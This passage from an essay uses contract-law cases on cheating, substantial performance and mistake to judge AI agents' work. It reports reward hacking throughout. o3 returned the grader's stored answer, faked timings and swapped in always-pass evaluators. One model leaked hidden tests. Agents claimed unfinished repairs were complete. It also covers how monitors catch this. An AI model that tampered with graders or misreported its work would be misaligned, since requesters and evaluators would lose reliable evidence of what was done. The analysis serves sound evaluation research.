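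The pattern on the backs of the cards was slightly closer to one long edge than to the other. A sharp-eyed gambler could see which edge of the next card was showing in the shoe, the box from which the croupier dealt. This was useless at first because all the cards had the same flaw. But Ivey's companion, Cheung Yin Sun, pretended to be superstitious and asked the croupier to turn some cards one way and some the other as she revealed them. The croupier did this for about eighty hands without knowing why, which left the sevens, eights and nines, the most valuable cards, facing the opposite way from the rest.

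Ivey then said that he had won with those cards and wanted to keep them. He had also asked for a shuffling machine, which would mix the cards without rotating them. From then on he could tell whether the first card of a hand would be a high one, which turned the casino's advantage of about 1 percent into an advantage of about 6.5 percent for him. While Sun was having the cards sorted, 8 of his 23 bets on "player" coincided with a high card, compared with 23 of 27 with the next shoe.

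Crockfords refused to pay. Both sides accepted that their betting contract contained an implied term against cheating, but Ivey argued that cheating requires dishonesty. The trial judge had found that he described what he did truthfully and believed it was fair.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Ivey. Lord Hughes pointed out that tripping an opponent in a race is cheating, though few people would call it dishonest. He declined to define cheating, but said it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper given the nature and rules of the game. Calling the technique "advantage play" didn't help, because the dispute was about whether the advantage was legitimate. Punto banco depends on cards arriving at random, and Ivey "took positive steps to fix the deck". Hughes added that a player who merely noticed that some cards had different backs and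 bet accordingly might not be cheating.

The best argument for Ivey is that the casino had agreed to everything. *One, Two, Sort the Shoe; Three, Four, Win Some More* (Carr, 2021) distinguishes cheating from playing with an advantage, such as a large vocabulary in Scrabble. It is about a second case involving the same technique. In 2012, Ivey and Sun won $9,626,000 over four visits to the Borgata, an Atlantic City casino that had granted five requests in advance, including the shuffling machine and a single set of cards for each session.

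In the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Marina District Development Co., LLC v. Ivey et al*, the judge accepted much of the argument. He found that the pair had broken no rule of baccarat, and that their false explanation was not fraud because they had not needed to give one. But they had broken their contract, which required both sides to obey the state's casino law, including its ban on marked cards. Although Ivey and Sun had never touched the cards, the judge interpreted "marked" according to its purpose and held that having a dealer turn a card so that its back reveals its value to one player is a way of marking it. The parties settled in July 2020 during an appeal, according to Law360's *Marina District Development Co., LLC v. Ivey et al*.

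Hughes thought Ivey and Sun had clearly deceived the croupier, while the American judge thought their story about superstition was immaterial. Both judges still found a breach, so a player can evidently interfere with the game without lying. Carr's Scrabble player doesn't interfere, because a large vocabulary doesn't change the bag of tiles.

This matters when an AI agent has permission to edit every file in a project, including the one that grades it. Changing that file may not break any access rule. Sun didn't break one either by asking for a card to be turned, but the casinos' consent to each move wasn't consent to a sorted deck.

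### Card counting

Ivey and Sun argued in New Jersey that edge-sorting was just like card counting. A card counter in blackjack remembers which cards have already appeared and bets more when the remaining ones favor the player. Kenneth Uston did this well enough that an Atlantic City casino, Resorts International, barred him from its blackjack tables in January 1979.

In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled for Uston. It held that only the state's Casino Control Commission could set the rules of casino games and exclude people for how they played them. The Commission's rule on reshuffling had improved the odds for card counters, and nothing suggested that Uston had broken any rule. Resorts admitted that other rules could virtually eliminate the counters' advantage, but those rules would slow the game and reduce the casino's profits.

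The decision rests on who makes the rules, so it doesn't establish that counting is fair under contract law. The court left open whether the Commission could ban counters. Gambling and the Law's *Nevada Supreme Court Orders Casino to Pay Card Counter* explains that casinos in most other places may turn counters away, although it describes them as merely players with enough skill to beat the game. Refusing to play with someone is different from accusing them of cheating. Likewise, a requester may stop using an AI system over unwelcome shortcuts, even if none of them broke a term.

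The court in the Borgata case distinguished edge-sorting from card counting, which relies on "memory and statistics, not a manipulation of the cards". A card counter watches cards that the dealer shows to the whole table and leaves the shoe as random as the rules made it, whereas an edge-sorter makes the shoe less random before betting. Like a card counter, an AI system that studies the visible tests and works out which outputs will pass uses information that the requester gave it. Its work may still fall short of the request, but the tests function as before.

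A system can also interfere with a grader without altering anything, by taking information that must stay hidden from the system for the check to work. Hughes mentions sneaking a look at an opponent's cards as an example of cheating, even though looking doesn't change the cards. Poker depends on hidden hands, just as punto banco depends on a random shoe and an exam depends on candidates not having the answer sheet.

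### What o3 did

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) is a detailed early account of leading language models interfering with their graders. It mainly concerns OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the grader compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the running grader for the answer that the grader had already calculated, then returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 changed the comparison so that the grader would accept any output as correct. In a third, it replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

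Returning the grader's stored answer, using a timer that doesn't wait for the work to finish, and making the evaluator always report success all interfere with the grader. A stored answer doesn't show that the system can solve the problem, and such a timer doesn't measure how long the work takes. An evaluator that always reports success gives no more assurance than a certificate from the builder's partner.

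How often o3 did such things depended heavily on the task. On HCAST, a large suite of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs, though it may have missed some. On one task in RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, METR eventually found reward hacking in every run. METR suggests that o3 could bypass the scoring function more easily in RE-Bench because it could see the whole function, which may also have made it more likely to think of doing so. The difference may also be because RE-Bench tasks are harder. These figures come from an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one.

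METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. Step six covers later evidence on such self-reports. Ivey sincerely thought his technique was fair and still lost, so a sincere "yes" from o3 would not have made the stored answer legitimate, although its "no" makes the case easier.

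On one RE-Bench task, METR tried four additions to the prompt to discourage o3 from exploiting the grader, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and most runs still included a plan to exploit it. Even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 did so in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

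A smaller replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, found reward hacking in all 10 runs of a similar task. Clearer instructions again made no difference, but an instruction that described the situation more fully reduced the count to 3 in 10. Ten runs are too few to estimate the size of that effect well, but the result suggests that wording can matter if it changes how the model interprets the exercise.

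In contract terms, "do not cheat" makes an implied term express, which removes an excuse without changing what the system owes. METR considers whether a model might see some evaluations as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking. That reading is weak for a request to write a fast program, and untenable once the prompt prohibits cheating.

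The people who had tried METR's tasks earlier had the same opportunity and a financial reason to score well, but METR knows of only one who exploited a task the way o3 did. This is some evidence that ordinary readers understood the unstated limit, as the bystander test requires. The evidence is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally caught them doing.

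Requesters can't rely on the score to reveal tampering. METR looked for suspiciously high scores in RE-Bench and had another model review the transcripts in HCAST. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, together they found five cases, only two of which both methods caught. People then had to read the flagged runs, which was easy if the model had described its plan and hard if they had to work it out from the code. METR also warns that penalizing a model in training whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to hide the behavior, and suggests fixing the exploited grader instead.

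### Is interference always a violation?

A rule that interference is always a violation would give the wrong answer for some ordinary programming jobs. The rule fits every example so far, and it is simple to apply because nobody has to estimate how much harm the tampering did.

Suppose a calendar program has a test that expects February 2028 to have 28 days. The program gives 29, which is correct because 2028 is a leap year. A coding agent that must make the tests pass could break the program so that it gives 28, report the faulty test, or change the test to expect 29. The last option changes the grader and raises the agent's score, but it also makes the test correct, and programmers routinely make such repairs.

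Building law gives a partial answer. The New York court allowed an owner to challenge a certificate for mistake as well as fraud, so a grader's error isn't always final. But a builder who thinks the architect has measured wrongly has to ask for a correction and can't write a new certificate. Whether the agent may edit a test therefore depends on what the test is for. If the requester has put the agent in charge of the whole project, including the tests, it may repair a faulty one as any other programmer on the team would. If the requester is using the tests to decide whether to accept the agent's work, the agent should leave them alone and report the mistake. When the agent can't tell which applies, reporting is safer and takes one sentence.

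If an agent calls its edit to a test a repair, the edited test should still fail bad work. For example, a test that expects 29 days in February 2028 will catch a program that ignores leap years, but a test that accepts any number will catch nothing. The reason for the new answer should also come from outside the agent's own code, such as from a calendar. An agent that just copies its program's output into the test is both doing the work and setting the standard for it.

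Some tasks cannot be passed honestly. *Hungry, Hungry Reward Hackers, and How We Catch Them* describes ImpossibleBench, which gives models contradictory coding tasks to see whether they cheat. The right outcome on these tasks is a failing score and an explanation. The paper also reports models exploiting the evaluation on realistic tasks that are difficult but not contradictory.

The simple rule also fails when the request is about the grader itself. A company may ask an agent to rewrite a scoring script, or to find ways of fooling one so that engineers can fix the weaknesses. The agent's task is then to change or defeat the grader. Whether an act counts as interference depends on what the particular task allows, and the same is true in baccarat. The Borgata judge noted that in some games the casino lets customers bend and even tear the cards, then throws the cards away after each hand.

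Even then, the requester usually has a separate way of checking the job. Suppose a company's tests take an hour to run and it asks an agent to make them faster. The agent works on the tests, and the company checks its work by timing them. If the agent makes the clock falsely show five minutes, it has interfered with that check. If it deletes the slow tests, it hasn't interfered, because the clock is still accurate, but it has broken an implied term that the tests should keep finding the same faults.

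A better rule is that a system may not interfere with the check on its own work unless someone entitled to change that check has allowed it, expressly or by implication, and understands what the change does. The rule requires understanding because the croupier agreed to turn the cards but didn't know that she was sorting them. A general permission to maintain the tests covers correcting the leap-year mistake, because anyone who gives that permission expects such repairs, but it doesn't cover replacing the evaluator with one that always reports success.

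In a programming contest task that METR describes, o3 often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it wasn't clearly cheating. The English gambling statute at issue in Ivey's case covers attempted interference, whether or not the cheat's chances improve. By that standard, trying to read the answers broke the term if o3 should have known that they were off limits. The attempt gave o3 no information, so any score it earned by other means is still good evidence.

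If an agent unknowingly breaks the timer while installing software, the score is worthless, but the agent hasn't cheated, because cheating normally requires a deliberate act. In one METR task that allowed only a small set of programming operations, models often used prohibited ones, and the scorer often failed to detect them. METR couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting the scorer or had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its count. Neither explanation makes this interference, because the models didn't touch the scorer. But they did break an express limit, which still applied even if they had forgotten it.

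## Step five: measure the shortfall

An AI system can deliver less than the requester asked for even without tampering with the grader. The fifth step is to measure how much is missing and decide what should follow.

The Restatement, in the sections reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, treats anything short of full performance as a breach, even if the defect is small and nobody was at fault. Under the doctrine of substantial performance, the other side must still pay, less a deduction, if the defects are small enough, but the shortfall is still a breach. A coding agent that misses a minor requirement has therefore violated the specification, though the violation may do the requester almost no harm.

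### The wrong pipe

George Kent hired Jacob & Youngs to build him a country house for a little over $77,000. The plumbing specification called for wrought iron pipe made in Reading. Construction ended in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The following March he learned that some of the pipe had come from other factories. His architect told the builder to redo the plumbing, but by then most of the pipe was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of the finished house. The builder refused and sued for the unpaid balance of $3,483.46.

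At the trial, the builder tried to show that the other pipe matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The judge excluded the evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. New York's highest court ruled for the builder by four votes to three. Cardozo (1921), in *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, pointed out that only the maker's name, stamped every six or seven feet, distinguished Reading pipe from other brands. Kent's architect had inspected the pipe on arrival and had not noticed the difference.

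Cardozo thought no formula could separate important departures from trivial ones. A court has to weigh the purpose of the requirement, the wish behind it, the builder's excuse, and how cruel strict enforcement would be. Here the pipe did the same job, the substitution resulted from a subcontractor's inattention (step six covers deliberate breaches), and compliance would have meant tearing out walls. But a builder has no general license to install whatever it considers "just as good", and no departure that substantially frustrates the contract's purpose is tolerable. Cardozo added that substituting an equivalent may matter more in art than in something merely useful.

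The court then had to set the deduction. The usual measure is the cost of correcting the work. Cardozo made an exception for cases where that cost is "grossly and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained". In those cases the owner gets only the difference in value between the promised work and the delivered work. His example was a foundation that should have been Vermont granite but contains some New Hampshire granite of the same quality, which nobody would rebuild the house to replace. For Kent's pipe, the difference in value was nominal or nothing.

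Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the builder's neglect was as bad as intent. The house needed at least 2,000 feet of pipe, but the foremen checked only the first delivery of about 1,000 feet. When the subcontractor later uncovered some 900 feet, all but 70 feet came from other makers. McLaughlin thought Kent was entitled to the Reading pipe he had contracted for, even if his reason was "a mere whim", just as an owner who orders plain Doric columns need not accept more expensive Corinthian ones.

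McLaughlin's argument is stronger for most AI requests than it was for Kent's house, because complying with a whim usually takes little effort. A user who asks for British spelling doesn't need a reason, and an agent that delivers American spelling can't justify it by saying the words mean the same thing.

### What was really at stake

Goldberg (2015), in *Rethinking Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, examined the trial record and found the decision less bold than its reputation. New York courts had already accepted substantial performance of building contracts for about half a century. Kent initially counterclaimed for $10,000 but withdrew the claim. Because he never had the pipe replaced, his contract limited the builder's potential loss to the final payment, about 5 percent of the price, so the builder did not face the cost of rebuilding the walls.

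Goldberg also found a clause that made any named brand only a standard. A builder who wanted to use another brand had to apply to the architect in writing. If the substitute pipe was equal to the named brand, the builder's only failure was not applying to use it.

Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott think Cardozo chose the wrong deduction. They argue that a builder should owe the full cost of completion even when it greatly exceeds the loss of value, because otherwise the builder has too little reason to take easy precautions, such as reading the name on the pipe. Goldberg replies that full liability would make builders spend too much on guarding against trivial deviations, and that customers would pay for it. He also cites the American Institute of Architects' standard contract, which reduces the price "as appropriate and equitable" when an owner keeps defective work.

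A court can also price each defect separately. In *Plante v. Jacobs* (1960), a Wisconsin builder had left out kitchen cabinets and put a living room wall a foot out of place. The court awarded the owners the cost of the cabinets but nothing for the wall. Moving the wall would have cost about $4,000, and its position made no difference to the market price of the house.

A shortfall can also deprive an owner of value that the market price doesn't measure. In *Ruxley v Forsyth*, an English builder dug a swimming pool six feet deep instead of seven and a half. The pool was still safe for diving and the property was worth as much as before, but the owner had wanted the extra depth. Rebuilding would have cost £21,560. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's award of £2,500 for the lost enjoyment. Goldberg thinks the judge probably made the number up, but it is still a better estimate of the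 owner's loss than zero or £21,560.

### How large is too large

Two English decisions give a rough idea of how large a shortfall can be before the customer is released from paying. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a decorator had furnished a flat for £750, and the customer still owed £350. A bookcase and a wardrobe had faults that would cost £55 to fix. The Court of Appeal held that the customer owed the balance less the £55, though one judge thought the case was close to the line. Lord Justice Denning said that only a breach going to the root of the contract, such as abandoning the work halfway, would release the customer from paying.

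The installer in *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972) got nothing for a £560 central heating system that left the house too cold and gave off fumes. Repairs would have cost £174, according to isurv's summary for surveyors, *Bolton v Mahadeva*. That was 31 percent of the price, compared with 7 percent in *Hoenig*, but the court relied less on the percentage than on the system's failure to heat the house properly. England's Law Commission later criticized the result because the householder kept a system he hadn't paid for.

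American courts ask a similar question in the form of whether a breach is "material". A material breach entitles the other side to stop performing. New Jersey Courts' *Bilateral Contracts* (1998), a set of model instructions for juries, lists the five factors in section 241 of the Restatement:

1. How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses.
2. How well money can compensate for that loss.
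3. How much the party in breach would forfeit.
4. How likely that party is to cure the failure, meaning to put the performance right.
5. How far that party acted in good faith.

The first factor usually matters most for an AI system's work, because requesters seldom receive compensation and the system has little to forfeit. The likelihood of cure is also useful, because a requester can often get a corrected version within minutes. Step six covers the fifth factor.

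### Where nearly right is not enough

Substantial performance doesn't apply if the parties have made exact compliance an express condition. In late 1986 the brokerage Oppenheimer & Co. agreed to sublet a floor of a Manhattan tower to Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co., which wanted to run telephone lines between that floor and another. Their letter agreement said there would be no sublease "unless and until" Oppenheimer delivered the building owner's written consent to the work, and that the deal would be "null and void" if Oppenheimer missed the deadline for doing so.

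On the last day, February 25, 1987, Oppenheimer's lawyer telephoned to say that the owner had agreed. The written consent reached Oppenheimer 23 days later, and by then the other firm had withdrawn. A jury found that Oppenheimer had substantially performed and awarded it $1.2 million. New York's highest court denied Oppenheimer the award in 1995, holding that the doctrine of substantial performance did not apply.

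The court explained the difference by quoting the contract scholar Samuel Williston. According to the passage, reproduced in New York Appellate Digest (2013), a condition the parties chose has "the same sanctity as the promise itself", and a court must generally enforce it even if the result is harsh. If the court supplied the condition, it can shape that condition to avoid hardship. New York Courts' *Aerotek, Inc. v MEPT 757 Third Ave., LLC* quotes the same decision for the rule that substantial compliance is enough for court-supplied conditions. Oppenheimer also had less to lose than a builder. It had built nothing on anyone else's land, and its new landlord had promised to pay the rent on the old floor if Oppenheimer couldn't find a subtenant.

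Cardozo accepted that parties could make every term a condition by "apt and certain words". Goldberg agrees with other commentators that Kent's contract contained such words, since it tied the final payment to the architect's certificate. But New York courts already let builders who had substantially performed collect the final payment without a certificate. Under the Restatement, a court may excuse an express condition that would cause disproportionate forfeiture, unless the condition was a material part of the exchange. In its example, based on Kent's house, the contract provides for payment "on condition that" the builder uses only Reading pipe, and a court could still order payment if the builder used another brand.

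Sales law is stricter. Under the perfect tender rule, a buyer may reject a delivery that differs from the contract in any respect. Cardozo gave the reason in passing: a seller can take back rejected goods and resell them, but a builder can't take back pipe that has become part of someone's house. American law softens the rule by letting the seller correct a defective delivery, or "cure" it, in some circumstances, even after the delivery date. Lawrence writes in *Cure After Breach of Contract Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts* that commentators hailed this as one of the most innovative provisions of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that American states have adopted.

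### Finding the conditions in an AI request

People rarely separate conditions from preferences when they write requests to an AI system. "Only if", "unless" and "do not proceed until" are fairly clear signs of a condition, because they make one thing depend on another, as the Oppenheimer letter did. "Must" is weaker evidence, because people put it in front of almost everything. If a prompt labels all thirty of its requirements critical, the label doesn't help identify which ones are conditions.

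Where the words leave doubt, the interpreter can ask what a near miss would be worth to the requester:

| Requirement | Best reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Deploy only if every security check passes" | Condition | The words make one step depend on another, and deployment may be hard to undo |
| "Prove the theorem" | All or nothing | A proof with one unfilled gap doesn't establish the theorem |
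| "Respond in under one second" | Usually a matter of degree | 1.02 seconds is nearly as good, unless another program stops waiting at one second |
| "Keep the summary to 300 words" | Usually a matter of degree | 310 words serve the same reader, unless a form cuts off the text |

The theorem shows that a requirement can be all or nothing without special wording, because nothing less serves the purpose. The requirement is strict because of Cardozo's limit on substantial performance rather than an express condition, but either way the performer gets no credit for almost meeting it.

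When a contract leaves doubt, the Restatement generally prefers the reading that reduces the risk of forfeiture. That preference is much weaker if the performer has nothing to forfeit. An agent unsure whether a written approval is a condition should assume that it is, since it loses little by waiting for the document. It shouldn't repeat Oppenheimer's mistake of treating a colleague's spoken approval as equivalent.

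A condition may also apply to only one stage of a job. isurv's *Holland Hannen & Cubitts v WHTSO* quotes an English judge's explanation that payment of money held back until completion usually depends on finishing the work, while interim payments may not. Suppose an agent has to copy ten databases and switch users over only if all ten copies match the originals. If the tenth doesn't match, the agent must not make the switch, but the nine good copies are still worth having.

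### Pricing ten failed tests

The share of tests a program passes can be a poor measure of the shortfall. In an invented example, a company pays $4,000 for a program that reads suppliers' documents and enters them in its accounts, and it expects to use the program for three years. Two versions of the program each pass 190 of 200 tests.

Version A can't read an old page layout that one supplier still uses. Five such invoices arrive each month, and a clerk who earns $30 an hour needs four minutes to type in each one. That is $2 an invoice, or $360 over three years. To cure the fault, a programmer would have to rebuild the part that reads pages, which would take 40 hours at $100 an hour.

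Version B reads every layout but treats credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, as bills. The wrong entries look normal, so the clerk has to check all 2,000 documents that arrive each month. Checking takes half a minute per document and costs $500 a month, or $18,000 over three years. A programmer could fix the fault in eight hours.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 95% | 95% |
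| Loss of value | $360 | $18,000 |
| Cost of cure | $4,000 | $800 |
| Deduction on Cardozo's approach | $360 | $800 |

Version A is substantial performance. Fixing the shortfall would cost eleven times as much as leaving it, so the company should pay $3,640. Version B resembles the heating system that failed to heat, since the company bought the program to keep correct accounts and can't trust any of the entries. The company may reject the program until someone fixes it. If it prefers to keep the program and arrange the repair itself, it can fairly deduct $800.

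If a coding agent can cure either fault for $20 of computing plus an hour of a programmer's time to check the result, the cost of cure falls to $120 for both versions. This is less than the $360 loss from version A, so cost is no longer a reason to leave that fault alone. The exception for disproportionate cost was meant for cases like pipe inside walls, and cheap repairs make such cases rarer.

### Repairs that fail at the next restart

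In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) measured a kind of shortfall that a quick look at the result would miss. They introduced faults into running software, such as a workplace chat system and an online shop, and gave AI agents an hour to repair each one. They tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs.

A repair had to pass two checks. The first measured speed and errors for three minutes while simulated users kept using the service. The second restarted the affected part or repeated the fault's trigger to see whether the repair held. It also checked that the agent had stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact.

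Agents passed both checks in 1,139 runs, or 38 percent. In another 990 runs, the service recovered but the repair failed the second check. A grader that checked only for recovery would have passed 71 percent of runs. Fu and colleagues count 782 failed runs in which the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

The instructions contained only the minimum the agents needed. Even if they didn't mention restarts, durability is an easy term to imply, because anyone asked whether a repair should survive one would say "of course". The shortfall is also large, because the service works this afternoon but will go down again, possibly at a worse time. A temporary recovery would satisfy the request if a manager had written, "Get the checkout working before the noon sale and we'll fix it properly tomorrow."

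Partial repairs rarely passed. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents passed 53 percent of the time when they carried out the whole reference solution, but in only 15 of 595 runs (2.5 percent) when they carried out part of it. They had declared the work complete in 549 of those 595 runs.

But the 990 runs that recovered and then failed were not equally bad. Some agents fixed the fault and then raised a limit on database connections above its permitted maximum. Fu and colleagues give such a run the same zero as one in which the agent did nothing, so in effect they treat every check as an express condition. That is defensible for live systems, where an apparently harmless excess can cause the next failure, but the score doesn't show how close an agent came to passing. The checks were also hidden from the agents, so a maximum like this one binds an agent only if the agent's instructions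 stated it or the agent could easily have looked it up.

The requester's loss from a temporary recovery is the same whether or not the agent chose it on purpose. It is uncertain how many agents did. Fu and colleagues describe the deliberate choice as a typical exploit, but the AI judges they used disagreed about how often exploits occurred. On the same 2,272 runs, GPT-6 Astra classified 3.2 percent as exploits and Claude Opus 5 classified none.

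### Does the doctrine suit unpaid work?

Substantial performance keeps builders from losing their pay over a minor defect, and it prevents the waste of tearing down sound walls. Neither reason fits an AI system well. The system earns nothing, and its user usually pays for the computing whether or not the work is good. Redoing the work is also often cheap. In Incident-Arena, a run cost $0.81 to $6.27 on average, depending on the model.

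AI output is therefore often closer to a crate of radios than to a house. A user can throw away a draft or a proposed code change and ask for another, and nobody is worse off. A sensible default for such work is something near the perfect tender rule: the requester may reject it for any real departure, and the system should get a chance to cure. This default is less suitable when a vendor charges only for successful jobs, because a customer might invent a defect to avoid paying. Goldberg suspects that Kent did something similar.

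Curing a defect can still be expensive even when each attempt is cheap. GPT-6 Astra did best in Incident-Arena, passing 59 percent of its runs, but it failed all fifteen runs on four of the twenty tasks. Another run would probably not have helped on those four. Someone also has to notice the defect and check the replacement, and that person's time may cost far more than the computing.

Some work can't be returned. An agent can't unsend an email to 40,000 customers, and a company that has used version B for a year has a year of wrong entries to untangle. Cardozo's distinction between work the owner can hand back and work that has become part of the house still applies to such jobs. Getting the work right the first time matters more when it can't be returned, and leaving a small defect uncorrected can do less harm than fixing it.

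The most useful remnant of the doctrine is partial credit. A grader that records only pass or fail can't distinguish version A from a program that does nothing. One that awards credit by the share of tests passed can't distinguish A from B. Contract law suggests checking the conditions first, with no credit if one fails, and then subtracting the shortfall as a fraction of the price:

credit = 1 − shortfall ÷ price, with a minimum of zero

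The choice of measure then determines which version scores higher. Version A scores 91 percent by loss of value but zero by a programmer's cost of cure. Version B scores zero by loss of value but 80 percent by cost of cure. Someone who will use the program as delivered needs to know the loss of value. A team that intends to finish the program needs the cost of cure, because it shows how much work is left.

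Partial credit in training carries the same risk that worried Schwartz and Scott. If skipping the tedious last part of every job reduces a model's reward by only 5 percent, the model may learn to skip it. Basing the deduction on the requester's loss reduces this risk when the skipped part is important, but the deduction may have to exceed the loss when that part would take little effort and the requester would hardly miss it.

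### Three scores from the same runs

The remedy for a violation can also change an experiment's apparent result. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task a system completes at a fixed success rate. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it, and fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

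When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three treatments of such runs:

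| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior is the same in all three rows. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if we count the cheating runs as failures, 50 percent if we discard them and 70 percent if we count them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so these tasks are beyond it, at it or within it, respectively. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, so a moderate change in success rates on the longest tasks can multiply the estimated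 horizon.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle figure extends to more than five years of full-time work. All three figures depend on how well METR detected the cheating, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

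Counting the cheating runs as failures is right for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because the requester didn't get the work. It works less well for estimating the most the model could do, which matters for judging danger, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. Counting the runs as successes is the hardest to justify, because it gives the model credit for the score even though the work wasn't done.

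Contract law has one more remedy, cure. For an evaluator, this means closing the loophole and rerunning the task to replace each cheating run with a legitimate success or failure. Rerunning takes more effort than relabeling the old runs, and the model may find another loophole, but it is the only one of these options that produces new evidence about whether the model can do the task.

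## Step six: ask what the system knew and disclosed

Two coding agents each leave out a check that the request called for. One overlooked it, while the other noticed it, decided it would take too long, and reported the job as finished. Hardly anyone would treat the two agents alike, even though the requester is missing the same check in both cases.

Lawyers disagree about how much this difference matters. *In (Partial) Defense of Strict Liability in Contract* argues that a party who breaks a promise is liable however careful it was. *The Role of Fault in Contract Law* replies that fault matters throughout the field, and that even liability for nonperformance rests in significant part on the fault of breaking a promise without sufficient excuse. *The Fault Lines in Contract Damages* finds that the reason for a breach has always influenced how courts measure damages. For AI systems, it makes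 sense to combine these views. An honest oversight is still a violation, but what the requester should do about it depends a good deal on what the system knew.

In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v. Kent* (N.Y. 1921), Cardozo was lenient about the wrong pipe partly because the substitution was neither fraudulent nor willful. "The willful transgressor must accept the penalty of his transgression," he wrote, while someone whose default is trivial and unintentional may hope for mercy if he offers to make up for it. A builder who knowingly installed another brand could not have counted on that mercy, even if the pipe was just as good. Good faith is also the fifth factor in the Restatement's test for material breach.

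There are two reasons to be equally strict with an AI system. A system that knowingly leaves something out has decided for the requester that they can do without it. It has also given the requester more reason to check the rest of its work than an isolated slip would. The partial credit described in step five should therefore go to innocent shortfalls, and knowing, undisclosed ones should usually get none.

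A violation is willful if the system knew that the request required something else and went ahead anyway. "Willful" has to mean more than "deliberate", since the system chooses every shortcut it takes. Claude chose the cabin upgrade, for example, but the airline's policy arguably allowed it.

### Taking advantage of a slip

Knowledge can also prevent a party from relying on the other side's words. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), London hide merchants negotiated to sell 30,000 Argentine hare skins to Hartog, a Belgian furrier. Every price they discussed was per skin, as was usual in the trade, but the merchants' written offer gave prices per pound. About three skins weigh a pound, so winter skins the merchants had recently quoted at tenpence each were now on offer for about threepence each. Hartog accepted, arranged the same day to resell the winter skins at a profit, and sued when the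 merchants refused to honor the offer.

Hartog lost because the judge was satisfied that he knew the offer contained a mistake. English lawyers call accepting an offer with that knowledge "snapping up" the offer.

The rule covers only mistakes about the terms of the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained this limit in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) using an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The trainer had to take the oats if the farmer knew only that he was wrong about their age, but not if the farmer knew the trainer thought he had been promised old oats.

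Suppose a user tells an agent to refund $5,000 on an order that cost $50.00. The mistake is in the instruction, and an agent that can see the order can't treat the larger figure as what the user asked for. Now suppose the user asks the agent to move a website to a cheaper server, wrongly believing that the new server is faster. An agent that moves the site has done what the user asked, but it should still tell the user that the new server isn't faster. The farmer had a right to keep quiet because he was bargaining for himself, whereas the agent is working for the user.

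### Trades at 250 times the market price

Hartog could read the offer and recognize the mistake. In *Quoine*, software made the offers and acceptances overnight, and no person on either side knew about them until later.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making, placing standing orders so that other people always had someone to trade with. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders. By April 19, few offers to sell ether for bitcoin remained, and the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

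That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be too few orders for this, so he had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to keep it running. The market rate that night was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

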